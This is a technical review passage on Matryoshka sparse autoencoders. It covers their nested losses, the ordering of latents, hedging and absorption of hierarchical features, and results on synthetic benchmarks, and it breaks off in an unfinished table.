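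The paper by McDougall and colleagues contains little about the Matryoshka loss. They discuss it in connection with the suite's multi-layer networks, which they tried to initialise from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs. This produced many near-duplicate latents from different layers, so they added a step that skips latents similar to ones already chosen. They also list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, and an appendix plots how often latents fire against their position in the dictionary.

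They never give the number of levels, the prefix lengths or the level weights. They also don't say whether the lengths were fixed or random, or whether the L0 penalty applied at every prefix.

The last omission matters more with this penalty than with an ordinary one. If the quadratic penalty applied at every prefix with the same target, it would push both the shortest prefix and the full dictionary towards $L^*$ active latents. Both can reach that target only if no latent after the shortest prefix fires. A workable version needs either a separate target for each level or a single penalty on the full code, and the paper doesn't make clear which DeepMind used.

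Other documents don't supply the missing details. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, mentions only "a version of Matryoshka loss". Google DeepMind's project web page, *Gemma Scope*, advertises Matryoshka training without giving details. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model lists dictionary sizes and L0 ranges but doesn't mention the nested loss.

Bolik and colleagues do print a formula when they describe these SAEs. It is a weighted sum of prefix losses, each with its own L1 penalty:

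$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\Bigl(\|x-\hat{x}^{(k)}\|^2+\lambda_k\|F^{(k)}(x)\|_1\Bigr).$$

Here $K$ is the number of levels, $F^{(k)}$ holds the activations in the $k$-th prefix, and $\alpha_k$ is the level weight. Bolik and colleagues give no values for these settings. The L1 penalty also does not match the quadratic L0 penalty in DeepMind's paper. The formula is best read as a general description of Matryoshka SAEs. Bolik and colleagues used the released SAEs and did not train them.

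A user can still cut a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at any position, since no latent's activation depends on the others. But these documents don't give the prefix lengths, so the user can't tell from them which cuts match a prefix that training optimised.

### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

Latents that stop firing are a particular problem for TopK and BatchTopK, because a latent that never makes the selection gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The usual remedy comes from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2024 paper behind TopK SAEs for language models. It gives the dead latents a task of their own, which is to reconstruct whatever the live latents have missed:

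$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = s\,\Bigl\|\sum_{i \in A} z_i\,d_i - (x-\hat{x})\Bigr\|^2 .$$

$A$ contains the dead latents with the largest activations on this input, up to a limit $k_{aux}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set that limit to half the dimension of the activation vector. The factor $s$ is the number of dead latents divided by $k_{aux}$, capped at 1, so the term shrinks as the number of dead latents falls below $k_{aux}$.

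In a Matryoshka SAE, the error of the full dictionary is the wrong target for a dead latent in an early group. Suppose the latent for "starts with E" has died, and the later latents for "elephant", "egg" and so on have each taken over part of its direction. The full dictionary then reconstructs E-words well. Its error contains hardly any of the "starts with E" direction, so the auxiliary loss would train the dead latent on unrelated errors. The first prefix's reconstruction still lacks the whole direction, and a latent there could remove a large error by learning it.

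Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix length $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux,m} = s_m\,\Bigl\|\sum_{i \in A_m} z_i\,d_i - (x-\hat{x}_m)\Bigr\|^2 .$$

$A_m$ now contains up to $k_{aux}$ dead latents, all from the group that ends at $m$, and $s_m$ depends on the number of dead latents in that group. The target is the error at prefix $m$. Training treats this target as a constant, so gradients from the auxiliary loss do not change the live latents. For the last group, the target is the error of the full dictionary, as in the standard version.

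The scaling factor $s_m$ stays small for the shortest prefix. The activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so $k_{aux}$ is 384, but this prefix has only 128 latents. If all of them died, $s_m$ would reach just one third, and with ten dead latents it would be about 0.03. The larger error at the short prefix partly compensates for this, but someone using very short prefixes might still want to set $k_{aux}$ separately for each group.

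Having one auxiliary term per level does keep the auxiliary loss from losing weight as the number of levels grows.

In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, the new loss reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them, and it helped most at low L0. The remaining dead latents fire occasionally, but far less often than the cutoff for being counted as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training has settled into a poor local minimum. They also attribute the weak results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to dead latents, so comparisons there may reflect this training problem more than the nested loss.

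### Nesting by the number of active latents

A different method goes by the same name. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, study CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Their loss also sums several reconstruction errors, but every level can draw on the whole dictionary. The levels differ in K, which doubles from one to the next:

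$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\|x - \hat{x}_{(k_i)}\|^2, \qquad k_i = 2^i,$$

where $\hat{x}_{(k_i)}$ uses the $k_i$ largest activations on that input. Zaigrajew and colleagues try equal weights and also weights that fall from $h$ at the smallest K to 1 at the largest. After training they can apply TopK with any K, or drop it and let every latent with a positive activation fire.

The levels are nested here too, since the two strongest latents on an input are always among its four strongest, but the latents in each level can change from one input to another. In the earlier table, the top two latents are 1 and 3 on input A and 1 and 5 on input B, so latent 5 belongs to the K = 2 level on input B but not on input A.

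The loss therefore does not fix an order for the latents. Renumbering them leaves every level's error unchanged, because TopK selects latents by activation size, regardless of position. With prefixes, however, moving a latent across a boundary generally changes the loss. One could rank the latents of a CLIP dictionary afterwards by how often TopK selects them at small K, but one could do the same for any TopK SAE.

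Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that small values of K capture coarse, high-level concepts. The worked example from the previous section suggests a reason for doubt. The child feature occurs on 5% of inputs, always together with its parent. At a level with K = 1, the hierarchical dictionary can use either the parent latent or the child latent on those inputs, and is left with a squared error of 1 each time. The absorbing dictionary has a single latent for the combination and makes no error:

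| Average error at the smallest level | Hierarchical dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting by prefix (first latent only) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nesting by K (strongest latent only) | 0.05 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly at K = 2, so nesting by K favours absorption in this example, and giving more weight to small K strengthens the preference. This tiny example leaves out most of what happens in a real model, but it shows that withholding the specific latent protects against absorption, and nesting by K never withholds it.

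The CLIP results also come from much denser codes than those in the language-model work. With the falling weights and a dictionary eight times as wide as the activation vector, about 17% of latents are active on an image, or roughly 1.4 per dimension of the vector. With equal weights, the figure is about 2 per dimension. Near-perfect reconstruction is much easier with that many active latents, so the low errors that Zaigrajew and colleagues report are weak evidence about how either kind of nesting would perform with a few dozen.

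## What can be derived about the order of latents

An early latent contributes to more of the summed errors than a late one. Any order that the nested loss produces must come from this asymmetry. We can use simple algebra to derive much about how strong that order is and which property of the latents it follows.

### The gradient on each latent

Let $r_m = x - \hat{x}_m$ be the residual at prefix length $m$, the part of the input that the first $m$ latents fail to reconstruct. The decoder direction $d_i$ enters $\hat{x}_m$ only when $m \ge i$. Leaving out the auxiliary term, the gradient is therefore

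$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i(x)\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ m \ge i}\beta_m\,r_m .$$

On inputs where latent $i$ fires, a gradient step moves its decoder direction towards the weighted sum of the residuals from every level that contains it. A latent that first appears at level $\ell$ of $L$ belongs to $L-\ell+1$ levels (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SAE++*). The table shows the totals for five levels, first with equal weights and then with weights that are multiplied by 0.75 at each level inward. Chanin and colleagues favoured that factor after a sweep on a language model.

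| Group | Total weight, equal levels | Total weight, shrinking by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

These totals don't mean that early latents learn five times faster, because Adam largely cancels constant factors in the gradient. The mix of residuals matters more. If the activations and all other directions stay fixed, setting the average gradient to zero gives

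$$d_i = \frac{\sum_{m \ge i}\beta_m\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i\,(r_m + f_i d_i)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\sum_{m \ge i}\beta_m},$$

where $r_m + f_i d_i$ is what the other latents in the prefix leave unexplained. Like the shared bias, the direction is a compromise between levels. For a latent in the first group, the shortest prefix has 20% of the say under equal weights but only about 10% under the shrinking ones, while the share of the full dictionary rises from 20% to 33%. A latent in the last group depends only on the full residual, as in an ordinary SAE.

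### Order between groups but not within them

Swapping latents within a fixed group doesn't change any of the reconstruction errors, so the 2,048 latents in the first group alone of the Gemma-2-2B SAE can be ordered in 2,048! ways with identical loss.

If all latents start from the same random distribution and the optimiser treats them alike, every position in a group has the same chance of ending up with a given feature. A plot of average firing frequency against position in the trained dictionary should then consist of flat steps, one per group. A slope within a step must have another cause, such as sorting during training.

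Linear autoencoders, which have no activation function, have even more freedom than SAEs. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) notes that with a few fixed prefixes, such a network can rotate the directions within a group without changing the reconstruction error of any prefix. An SAE generally can't, because rotation would mix the activations, making many of them negative or changing them from zero to nonzero.

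Random prefixes break the remaining symmetry. With nine random prefixes per batch plus the full dictionary, latent $i$ has an average total weight of $1 + 9\,P(m \ge i)$, where $m$ is the length of one random prefix. This falls from each position to the next wherever a prefix can end. With the Pareto exponent of 0.5 that Bussmann and colleagues used in their toy model and a minimum length of 1,

$$P(m \ge i) = \frac{i^{-1/2} - D^{-1/2}}{1 - D^{-1/2}}, \qquad P(m = i) \approx \frac{1}{2\,i^{3/2}} .$$

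The second formula gives the chance that a prefix ends right after latent $i$, which is the only case in which the loss distinguishes it from latent $i+1$. The same settings in a dictionary of 25,000 latents would give:

| Latent $i$ | Chance that one draw includes it | Average loss terms per batch | Batches per split between $i$ and $i+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100 | 9% | 1.8 | 220 |
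| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.03 | 220,000 |

The Gemma runs by Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 batches. In a run of that length, a random prefix would end between latents 10,000 and 10,001 about once. A prefix would end between latents 10,000 and 20,000 about once every 38 batches, but the pressure to order those two latents is still weak. The total weight falls from 10 at the first latent to 1 at the last, and nine-tenths of that drop happens within the first 90 positions. Random prefixes can therefore rank the earliest latents quite finely, but they order most of the dictionary only roughly.

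### What the loss sorts by

Suppose the features have orthogonal directions and each has one latent that recovers it exactly. Feature $j$ is present with probability $P_j$ and strength $a_j$. A level without its latent has an extra expected error of $P_j a_j^2$, which we can call the feature's energy. If the latent is in group $g_j$, then $g_j - 1$ levels lack it, so with equal weights the summed loss is

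$$\sum_j (g_j - 1)\,P_j\,a_j^2 .$$

Swapping two latents so that the higher-energy feature comes earlier always lowers this sum. The loss is therefore lowest when the features with the most energy are in the first group, those with the next most are in the second, and so on, though gradient descent may not reach this minimum. A shared bias changes the ranking at the top because it can supply a feature's average value. For independent features, the energy becomes $P_j(1-P_j)a_j^2$, so a feature present on nearly every token ranks lower.

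Talukder and colleagues prove a similar result for linear autoencoders. They assume centred data, no more latents than input dimensions, distinct eigenvalues and a loss term at every prefix length. The best reconstruction from $m$ directions then uses the $m$ principal directions along which the data vary most. Only ordering the directions from largest variance to smallest achieves this at every $m$. The proof has the same form as the sum above, with the $k$-th principal direction adding its variance to the error of each of the $k-1$ shorter prefixes.

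A feature's energy depends on its strength as well as its frequency. A feature with strength 1 on 20% of tokens has energy 0.2, while one with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has energy 1 and comes first. The formula has no term for generality, so nothing in it would put a feature for "names of rivers" ahead of one for "the".

Within a parent–child pair, though, ordering by energy usually puts the parent first, as desired. The parent is at least as frequent as the child, so it has more energy unless the child is much stronger. A child present in a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences comes first only if it is more than $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as strong as the parent. This threshold is about 2.2 for $q = 0.2$, and about 32 for a word that makes up a thousandth of the tokens starting with the same letter.

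David Chanin raised a case where this fails soon after the method appeared. A parent with probability 0.3 and strength 2 has energy 1.2, while a child with probability 0.15 and strength 10 has energy 15. With prefixes of length 1 and 2, three dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly from both latents but differ at the first level:

| First latent | Second latent | Error at the first level |
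|---|---|---|
| Parent | Child | 15 |
| Child | Parent, whenever present | 1.2 |
| Child plus the parent's direction | Parent, only when alone | 0.6 |

The last row is absorption, and it has the lowest loss even without a sparsity penalty. An ordinary SAE without a penalty would have the same loss for all three. So the nested loss encourages absorption when the child comes first. Chanin thought this might never happen in real language models. The example needs a child that is both common and five times as strong as its parent, which seems unlikely for words and their first letters.

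### Why a short prefix mixes features

The sorting argument gave every feature its own latent, but a short prefix has too few latents for that. The simplest case is a level with one latent and the parent–child pair from the worked example, both with strength 1, where the child is present on 20% of the parent's occurrences. If the latent has unit direction $d$ and activation $d^\top x$, its expected error is

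$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

The best direction is the eigenvector of the second-moment matrix $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. Inputs without the parent are zero and only rescale $M$, so we can leave them out. In the coordinates $(p, c)$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \frac{1.2 + \sqrt{0.8}}{2} \approx 1.047,$$

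and the eigenvector is proportional to $p + 0.236\,c$. The latent carries about 0.24 of the child per unit of parent, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues observed in a trained one-latent SAE. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, since the child is present only when the parent is and the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

Features that are correlated but not nested can mix too. Suppose a latent fires at a constant strength of 1 exactly when feature $f_1$ is present. The best bias is the average input when the latent is off, and the best decoder direction makes up the difference when it is on:

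$$d = f_1 + \bigl[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\bigr]\,f_2 .$$

Positively correlated features enter with a plus sign, anti-correlated features enter with a minus sign, and independent features do not enter. This matches what Chanin and colleagues found in toy SAEs trained with a low sparsity penalty.

Only part of the linear theorem therefore carries over to SAEs. The gradient formula applies unchanged because it needs only a reconstruction that sums contributions from individual latents. Under the conditions above, SAEs also tend to learn high-variance directions first. The recovery of principal directions does not carry over, because an SAE has more latents than dimensions and a sparse, nonlinear code. Recovering them would be undesirable anyway, because the first principal direction of parent–child data mixes the two features, so a network that recovers it has hedged.

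### Balancing hedging against absorption

The level weight controls how much of the child ends up in the parent latent. Take two levels, with weight $\beta$ on the inner one and 1 on the outer one. Let the first latent have direction $p + \varepsilon c$ and fire with strength 1, while the second supplies the missing $(1-\varepsilon)c$ when the child is present. Per occurrence of the parent, the summed error is

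$$\beta\bigl[(1-q)\varepsilon^2 + q(1-\varepsilon)^2\bigr] + (1-q)\varepsilon^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{q\beta}{\beta + 1 - q}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, this equals $\tfrac{1}{9}$, as in the worked example. It falls to about 0.05 at $\beta = 0.25$ and approaches 0.2 as $\beta$ grows. The limit is slightly below 0.24 because the activation here is fixed.

Hedging adds some of the child direction to the parent's encoder, so the parent latent fires more strongly when the child is present. Absorption subtracts some of it, as in the elephant example's encoder $e - \delta c$, so the latent fires less strongly or not at all. A large inner weight produces hedging, and a small one produces absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate $\beta$ at which the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally likely children, $\beta = 0.25$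 gave a nearly perfect result.

The cancellation happens only in the encoder. Hedging also changes the parent's decoder direction, but absorption does not, so only lowering $\beta$ can reduce that part of the error.

A single $\beta$ also can't suit every child. When the three children had conditional probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, Chanin and colleagues found the best compromise at about $\beta = 0.17$, with the rarest child still slightly absorbed and the most common one slightly hedged. The formula suggests this is because hedging grows steeply with a child's frequency ($\varepsilon$ is 0.003, 0.035 and 0.13 for the three children taken separately), while the threshold for absorption in the worked example didn't depend on frequency. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent, but leave this to future work.

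### Whether the first latent matches the parent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a sparsity threshold for Matryoshka SAEs on the condition that the first latent already points in the parent's direction. Their model is a family of $K$ children, such as apple, banana and pear under "fruit". Each child is active independently and has the vector $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and all these directions are orthogonal. With $k$ children active (the set $S$), the input is

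$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_{i \in S} r_i .$$

An ordinary SAE could use one latent for each of the $k$ active children, with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda k$ and no reconstruction error. It could also use a single latent for $v$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ and an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The second option has lower loss when $\lambda > \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. If Matryoshka training fixes the first latent at $v$, firing a further latent for each $r_i$ lowers the loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. With two active children, the value of $\lambda$ above which the SAE stops using separate latents for the children therefore falls from $2\alpha^2$ to $\alpha^2$.

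Zhang and colleagues call the loss of the child latents "absorption", whereas absorption in the usual sense leaves gaps in the parent latent. They make this distinction themselves and see no conflict with the reported reductions in absorption, though the shared name could make the loss look like evidence that Matryoshka training makes absorption worse.

They also acknowledge that the condition on the first latent needs an extra assumption, about centring, symmetry or optimisation. Their argument for it maximises the average absolute projection of the inputs onto the first direction, whereas squared error calls for the average squared projection. With that correction, the best direction for a one-latent level in their model is

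$$v + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i ,$$

the average of all the child vectors. The amount of $v$ in the input and the total amount of the $r_i$ are both proportional to $k$, so the best single latent captures both. Centring the data doesn't help, because the fluctuations around the mean lie along the same direction.

The condition therefore narrowly fails in their model. For eight children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine between the best direction and $v$ is 0.985. The threshold changes more, because the first latent already supplies part of every child's direction. Firing the whole set of active child latents lowers the loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2(1 - k/K)$. With two of eight children active, the threshold is $0.75\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha^2$. In either case, the proposition assumes that the general latent comes first, so it can't be used to explain that order.

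### Order by variance and order by meaning

A high-variance direction isn't necessarily meaningful. Talukder and colleagues built a dataset that illustrates this. It has 50 coordinates of noise, the largest with a standard deviation of 5, and 19 coordinates that distinguish 20 classes but vary little within each class. The leading principal directions lie in the noise, so a nested reconstruction loss puts noise first. When the objective is to separate the classes, the ideal order starts with the informative directions instead. Nesting therefore imposes an order that depends on the training objective.

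Zhao and colleagues examine what happens when a meaningless direction ends up early in the order. They compare Matryoshka SAEs with their own method, SAE++, which trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one to group them into broader concepts. For the analysis, they replace the Matryoshka SAE with a linear model with orthonormal directions and assume that each level has an ideal subspace containing the concepts that belong there. They define the mismatch at a level as the squared distance between the projection onto the prefix's directions and the projection onto the ideal subspace.

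A nuisance direction, which is orthogonal to every ideal subspace, takes the place of a meaningful one. Each prefix that contains it has one wrong direction and is missing a right one, which adds at least 2 to the mismatch at that level. With five levels, a nuisance direction adds at least 10 in total if it is in the first group and at least 2 if it is in the last.

This follows almost directly from the definition of a prefix. The same count applies to useful directions, whose benefits also recur at every level. Zhao and colleagues also show that, after dividing out the repeated counting, the mismatch in SAE++ is no larger than in a Matryoshka SAE with at least as many errors. This comparison is less informative than it sounds because it assumes that every Matryoshka error is completely unrelated to the intended concepts and so has the maximum size of 2, while an SAE++ error can be any size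 up to 2.

Zhao and colleagues present the theorem as a structural analysis, not a guarantee about training. It assumes that nuisance directions are already in place. The energy argument suggests they would get there when they account for more of the squared activation than the meaningful features competing for the same positions. How often that happens depends on the language model's activations, which none of these derivations describe.

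## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The derivations compare dictionaries written in advance, so they don't show which dictionary training will find. Experiments on synthetic data can show this because the experimenter builds the inputs from known features. Each feature is given a direction, a frequency and a strength, and each input is the sum of the features present. After training, each latent's decoder direction should match the direction of a known feature, and the latent should fire on the inputs that contain that feature.

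Synthetic experiments can't show that a language model's activations are built the way the synthetic data is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, and that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. They treat their benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE that fails on data made to fit its assumptions probably won't do better on real activations, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

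### A tree of twenty features

Bussmann and colleagues' toy model has twenty features arranged in a tree. Eleven are children of the root, which is always present and doesn't count as a feature. Three of the eleven have three children each, and a child can occur only with its parent. The inputs have 20 dimensions, so the twenty feature directions can all be orthogonal and superposition isn't necessary.

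Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data. Both had 20 latents, a ReLU activation and an L1 penalty, and were trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 200 inputs. The Matryoshka SAE used ten prefixes per batch, nine of them with random lengths.

The ordinary SAE showed typical absorption. Its parent latents did not fire whenever one of their children was present, and the children's decoder directions closely resembled the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active no matter which child was present. The matrix of cosine similarities between its latents and the true features was nearly diagonal.

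The conditions were about as easy as they could be, with one latent for every feature and no overlap between directions. Even so, the Matryoshka SAE learned the true features on most runs but not all, according to Nabeshima, who built the original version of this toy model. In the failed runs, a few latents, most often just one, got stuck in a bad state. Nabeshima also found that training solved the toy model about as often without re-sorting the latents as with it, so recovering the parent features doesn't depend on sorting.

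### Why the match is only near-diagonal

Chanin asked in the comments on Nabeshima's post whether the small off-diagonal values came from sampling the prefixes. Nabeshima tested this by including every possible prefix in every batch. The same mixing appeared in the better of two runs, and in the other run one feature ended up without a latent. Random sampling therefore can't be the main cause of the mixing, though two runs are too few to show much about how often training fails.

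Nabeshima blamed the effect worked out in the previous section, in which the parent latent takes in a little of each child in prefixes without the child latents. In prefixes that include the child latents, those latents have to correct for this. Suppose the parent latent includes a tenth of each of three child features that never occur together. When the first child feature is present, its latent must add the missing nine-tenths of its own direction and subtract a tenth of each sibling's. The decoder directions of two such siblings have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, even though the true directions are at right angles.

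This fits the pattern in the grid, where parents slightly resemble their children and siblings point slightly away from each other. Nabeshima could not explain why the child latents also had a very small negative similarity to their parent. One possibility is that the child latents subtract some of the parent direction to correct for an excess. Nabeshima had seen parent latents fire a little more strongly when a child was present, which would add too much of that direction.

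Chanin reduced the problem to one parent feature and two child features, all orthogonal and with strength 1. The Matryoshka SAE had an inner level of one latent and a full dictionary of three, with no sampling or sorting. The first latent found the parent but also contained parts of both children, and each child latent had a negative component of the other child. An ordinary SAE with a single latent learned the same mixture as the inner level. This was the first sign of what Chanin later called feature hedging.

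Chanin and colleagues later confirmed that a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here. They calculated the loss of a one-latent SAE as its direction moved from the parent to the child. The parent occurred alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The minimum lay between the two features, in the same place for L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1. The second-moment calculation from the previous section puts this minimum at about $p + 0.30c$. They also swapped the two percentages, so that the parent usually occurred with its child. The same calculation then gives $p + 0.85c$, where the latent represents the pair almost as a single feature.

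They also found that adding a second latent prevents the mixing when features are merely correlated. Two-latent SAEs recovered both features perfectly, whether the features tended to occur together or apart. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE can't avoid mixing this way, because the nested loss is designed to make them reconstruct the input without the extra latents.

### Whether the mixture is a mistake

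Nabeshima wasn't sure that a mixed parent latent is wrong. Suppose two children never occur together and each is present in 40% of the inputs that contain the parent. Those inputs then form three clusters, one for the parent alone and one for the parent with each child. The clusters have cosine similarities between 0.5 and 0.71. It seems reasonable to learn a latent that means "one of these three clusters is active", and its best direction would include some of both children.

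Chanin replied that an SAE should at least recover the true features in toy settings where they are known. If it can't do this even without superposition, he saw little reason to trust what it finds in a language model. He also conceded that his toy features were probably more common than many real ones, which would exaggerate the effect.

The disagreement is partly about what the latent is for. A latent with direction $p + 0.4c_1 + 0.4c_2$ can still fire whenever the parent is present, so it may work well as a detector. But the mixture is a problem for steering, because adding that direction to a model's activations to strengthen the parent concept would also strengthen both child concepts.

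### Tuning the level weight

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the level weight β can balance hedging against absorption. They used four features in 50 dimensions, again with strength 1 and at right angles to each other. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children was present on 15% of the inputs that had the parent. The SAE had four latents and one inner level containing only the first latent. They trained it on 100 million inputs.

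The values in the last column of the table come from the formula for $\varepsilon$ in the previous section. They are approximate because the formula treats each child separately and holds the parent latent's activation fixed.

| Inner level weight | Each child's effect on the parent latent's encoder | Predicted share of each child in the parent's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detached loss (β → ∞) | Positive component (hedging) | 0.15 |
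| 0.25 | Roughly none | 0.03 |
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | Negative component (absorption) | 0 |

With the detached loss, the first latent behaved like a one-latent SAE. At β = 0.25 the opposing components nearly cancelled, and the SAE came close to the true features.

Chanin and colleagues started each SAE at the correct solution and trained it from there, to keep the latents in the same order and make the plots easy to compare. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the correct solution is nearly stable at β = 0.25, but not that training from a random start would reach that solution or that the parent would end up first.

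This value of β doesn't transfer to other data either. Chanin and colleagues consider equally common child features unrealistic, and they had to retune β by hand to about 0.17 for the unequally common ones in the previous section. The result was imperfect but much better than full hedging or full absorption, which suggests that a rough setting may be good enough.

### Matching pursuit on the same tree

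Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, reused the twenty-feature tree to test a different kind of SAE, whose encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the latent that best matches what remains of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution. After it subtracts a parent feature, only the child feature remains to be matched.

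They compared it with an ordinary ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, training on batches of 200 for 15,000 steps. They also varied the correlation between sibling directions from 0 to 0.9.

When siblings were at right angles, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The main text reports that the Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption and preserved the hierarchy, but produced negative correlations between siblings, as Nabeshima's explanation predicts. However, the appendix describes the Matryoshka SAE as mitigating absorption only occasionally, and at least two of the plotted runs failed. Nabeshima reported success on most runs of a similar task, so reliability seems to depend on details of the setup. One possible factor is training length, which was 15,000 steps instead of Nabeshima's 20,000.

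The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the dictionary exactly at sibling correlations of 0 and 0.3 and partly at 0.6, but all four methods did badly at 0.9. The Matryoshka SAE never captured the sibling correlations well. This is unsurprising because siblings with similar directions share a common part, and in this tree a child is present in 60% of a parent's occurrences. Training a parent latent without its children therefore strongly encourages it to include that common part.

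The test suits matching pursuit unusually well because the data contain no noise and the matching-pursuit encoder could keep adding latents until it had reconstructed almost all of the input, whereas the other three had a target of 1.36 active latents on average. On a larger benchmark with overlapping features, the ranking reversed.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built that benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Base firing probabilities range from 0.05% for the rarest feature to 40% for the most common. An input contains 34 features on average.

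About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children down to a depth of three. Siblings never occur together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The remaining features have no parent, but weak random correlations connect features throughout the model.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The Matryoshka version used BatchTopK with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and computed the auxiliary loss separately for each prefix. Every SAE trained on 200 million inputs, with five random seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45.

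Two scores measure the quality of the latents. The first is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches its decoder direction. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The second score is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features paired one to one.

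The Matryoshka SAE had the best results on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the inputs poorly. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed them best but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shrank the space from 1,536 dimensions to 256, which made the features overlap more, the matching-pursuit SAE's reconstruction improved while its latents got worse. It apparently used accidental overlaps to fit the inputs without finding the features. Experiments on the twenty-feature tree couldn't have revealed this weakness because its features have no such overlaps.

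Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead under different correlations, firing frequencies and amounts of superposition, and on deeper trees with six levels. In the one exception, the strength of each feature varied a great deal between inputs, and ordinary L1 SAEs matched the true directions best. The variations don't include a dataset without hierarchy, which would have shown how much of the lead comes from handling parent and child features.

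An F1 of 0.88 is also well below the score achievable on this data. Logistic regression classifiers, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data to be linear, and the classifiers detected the features easily, so nonlinear features or a lack of information can't explain the gap.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a 2026 post, describes how Anthropic's model Claude closed most of this gap overnight. Told to improve SAEs on the benchmark, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it raised F1 to 0.97, so the earlier limit was not inherent in the benchmark. Part of the gain came from combining the nested loss with an encoder that Claude adapted from a 2010 dictionary-learning paper.

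The new design may not work as well elsewhere. In the same post's discussion, Chanin suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and planned to test the design on models with different properties. One reader pointed out that the decoder directions were still clearly inaccurate, even though the latents fired at nearly the right times. Hedging could produce that combination, since a latent that mixes features can still be a good detector.

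### A predicted threshold that still needs a test

Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data to check their formula for the penalty at which one shared latent starts to give a lower loss than separate latents for several active children. They generated 20,000 inputs in 64 dimensions for each of 30 combinations of family size and child strength, with each child active 30% of the time. The switch to a shared latent occurred within 5.3% of the predicted penalty in all 30 cases.

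That agreement is little evidence about training, because the check just calculates the loss for both options on each input and records which is lower. It mainly confirms that the formula still works when the number of active children varies. Zhang and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the prediction was off by three active latents because the trained dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's specific parts.

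All of these SAEs were ordinary. Zhang and colleagues write that synthetic runs also confirmed the lower threshold they predict for Matryoshka SAEs, $\alpha^2$, but they give no numbers. The corrected calculation in the previous section gives an even lower value, so measuring the penalty at which a trained Matryoshka SAE stops using child latents would help show whether its first latent has learned only the parent or also part of every child.

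### Frequent features and general features

Most of these experiments measure whether latents match features and provide much less evidence about the order of the latents. The activation plots by Bussmann and colleagues pair each true feature with its closest latent, regardless of that latent's position in the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average their detection scores over all latents, so the scores don't show whether the first 128 latents match the 128 roots.

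Even a plot of position against feature would leave the main question open, because the general features in these datasets are also the frequent ones. The probabilities that Costa and colleagues give for the twenty-feature tree make this plain:

| Type of feature | Number | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
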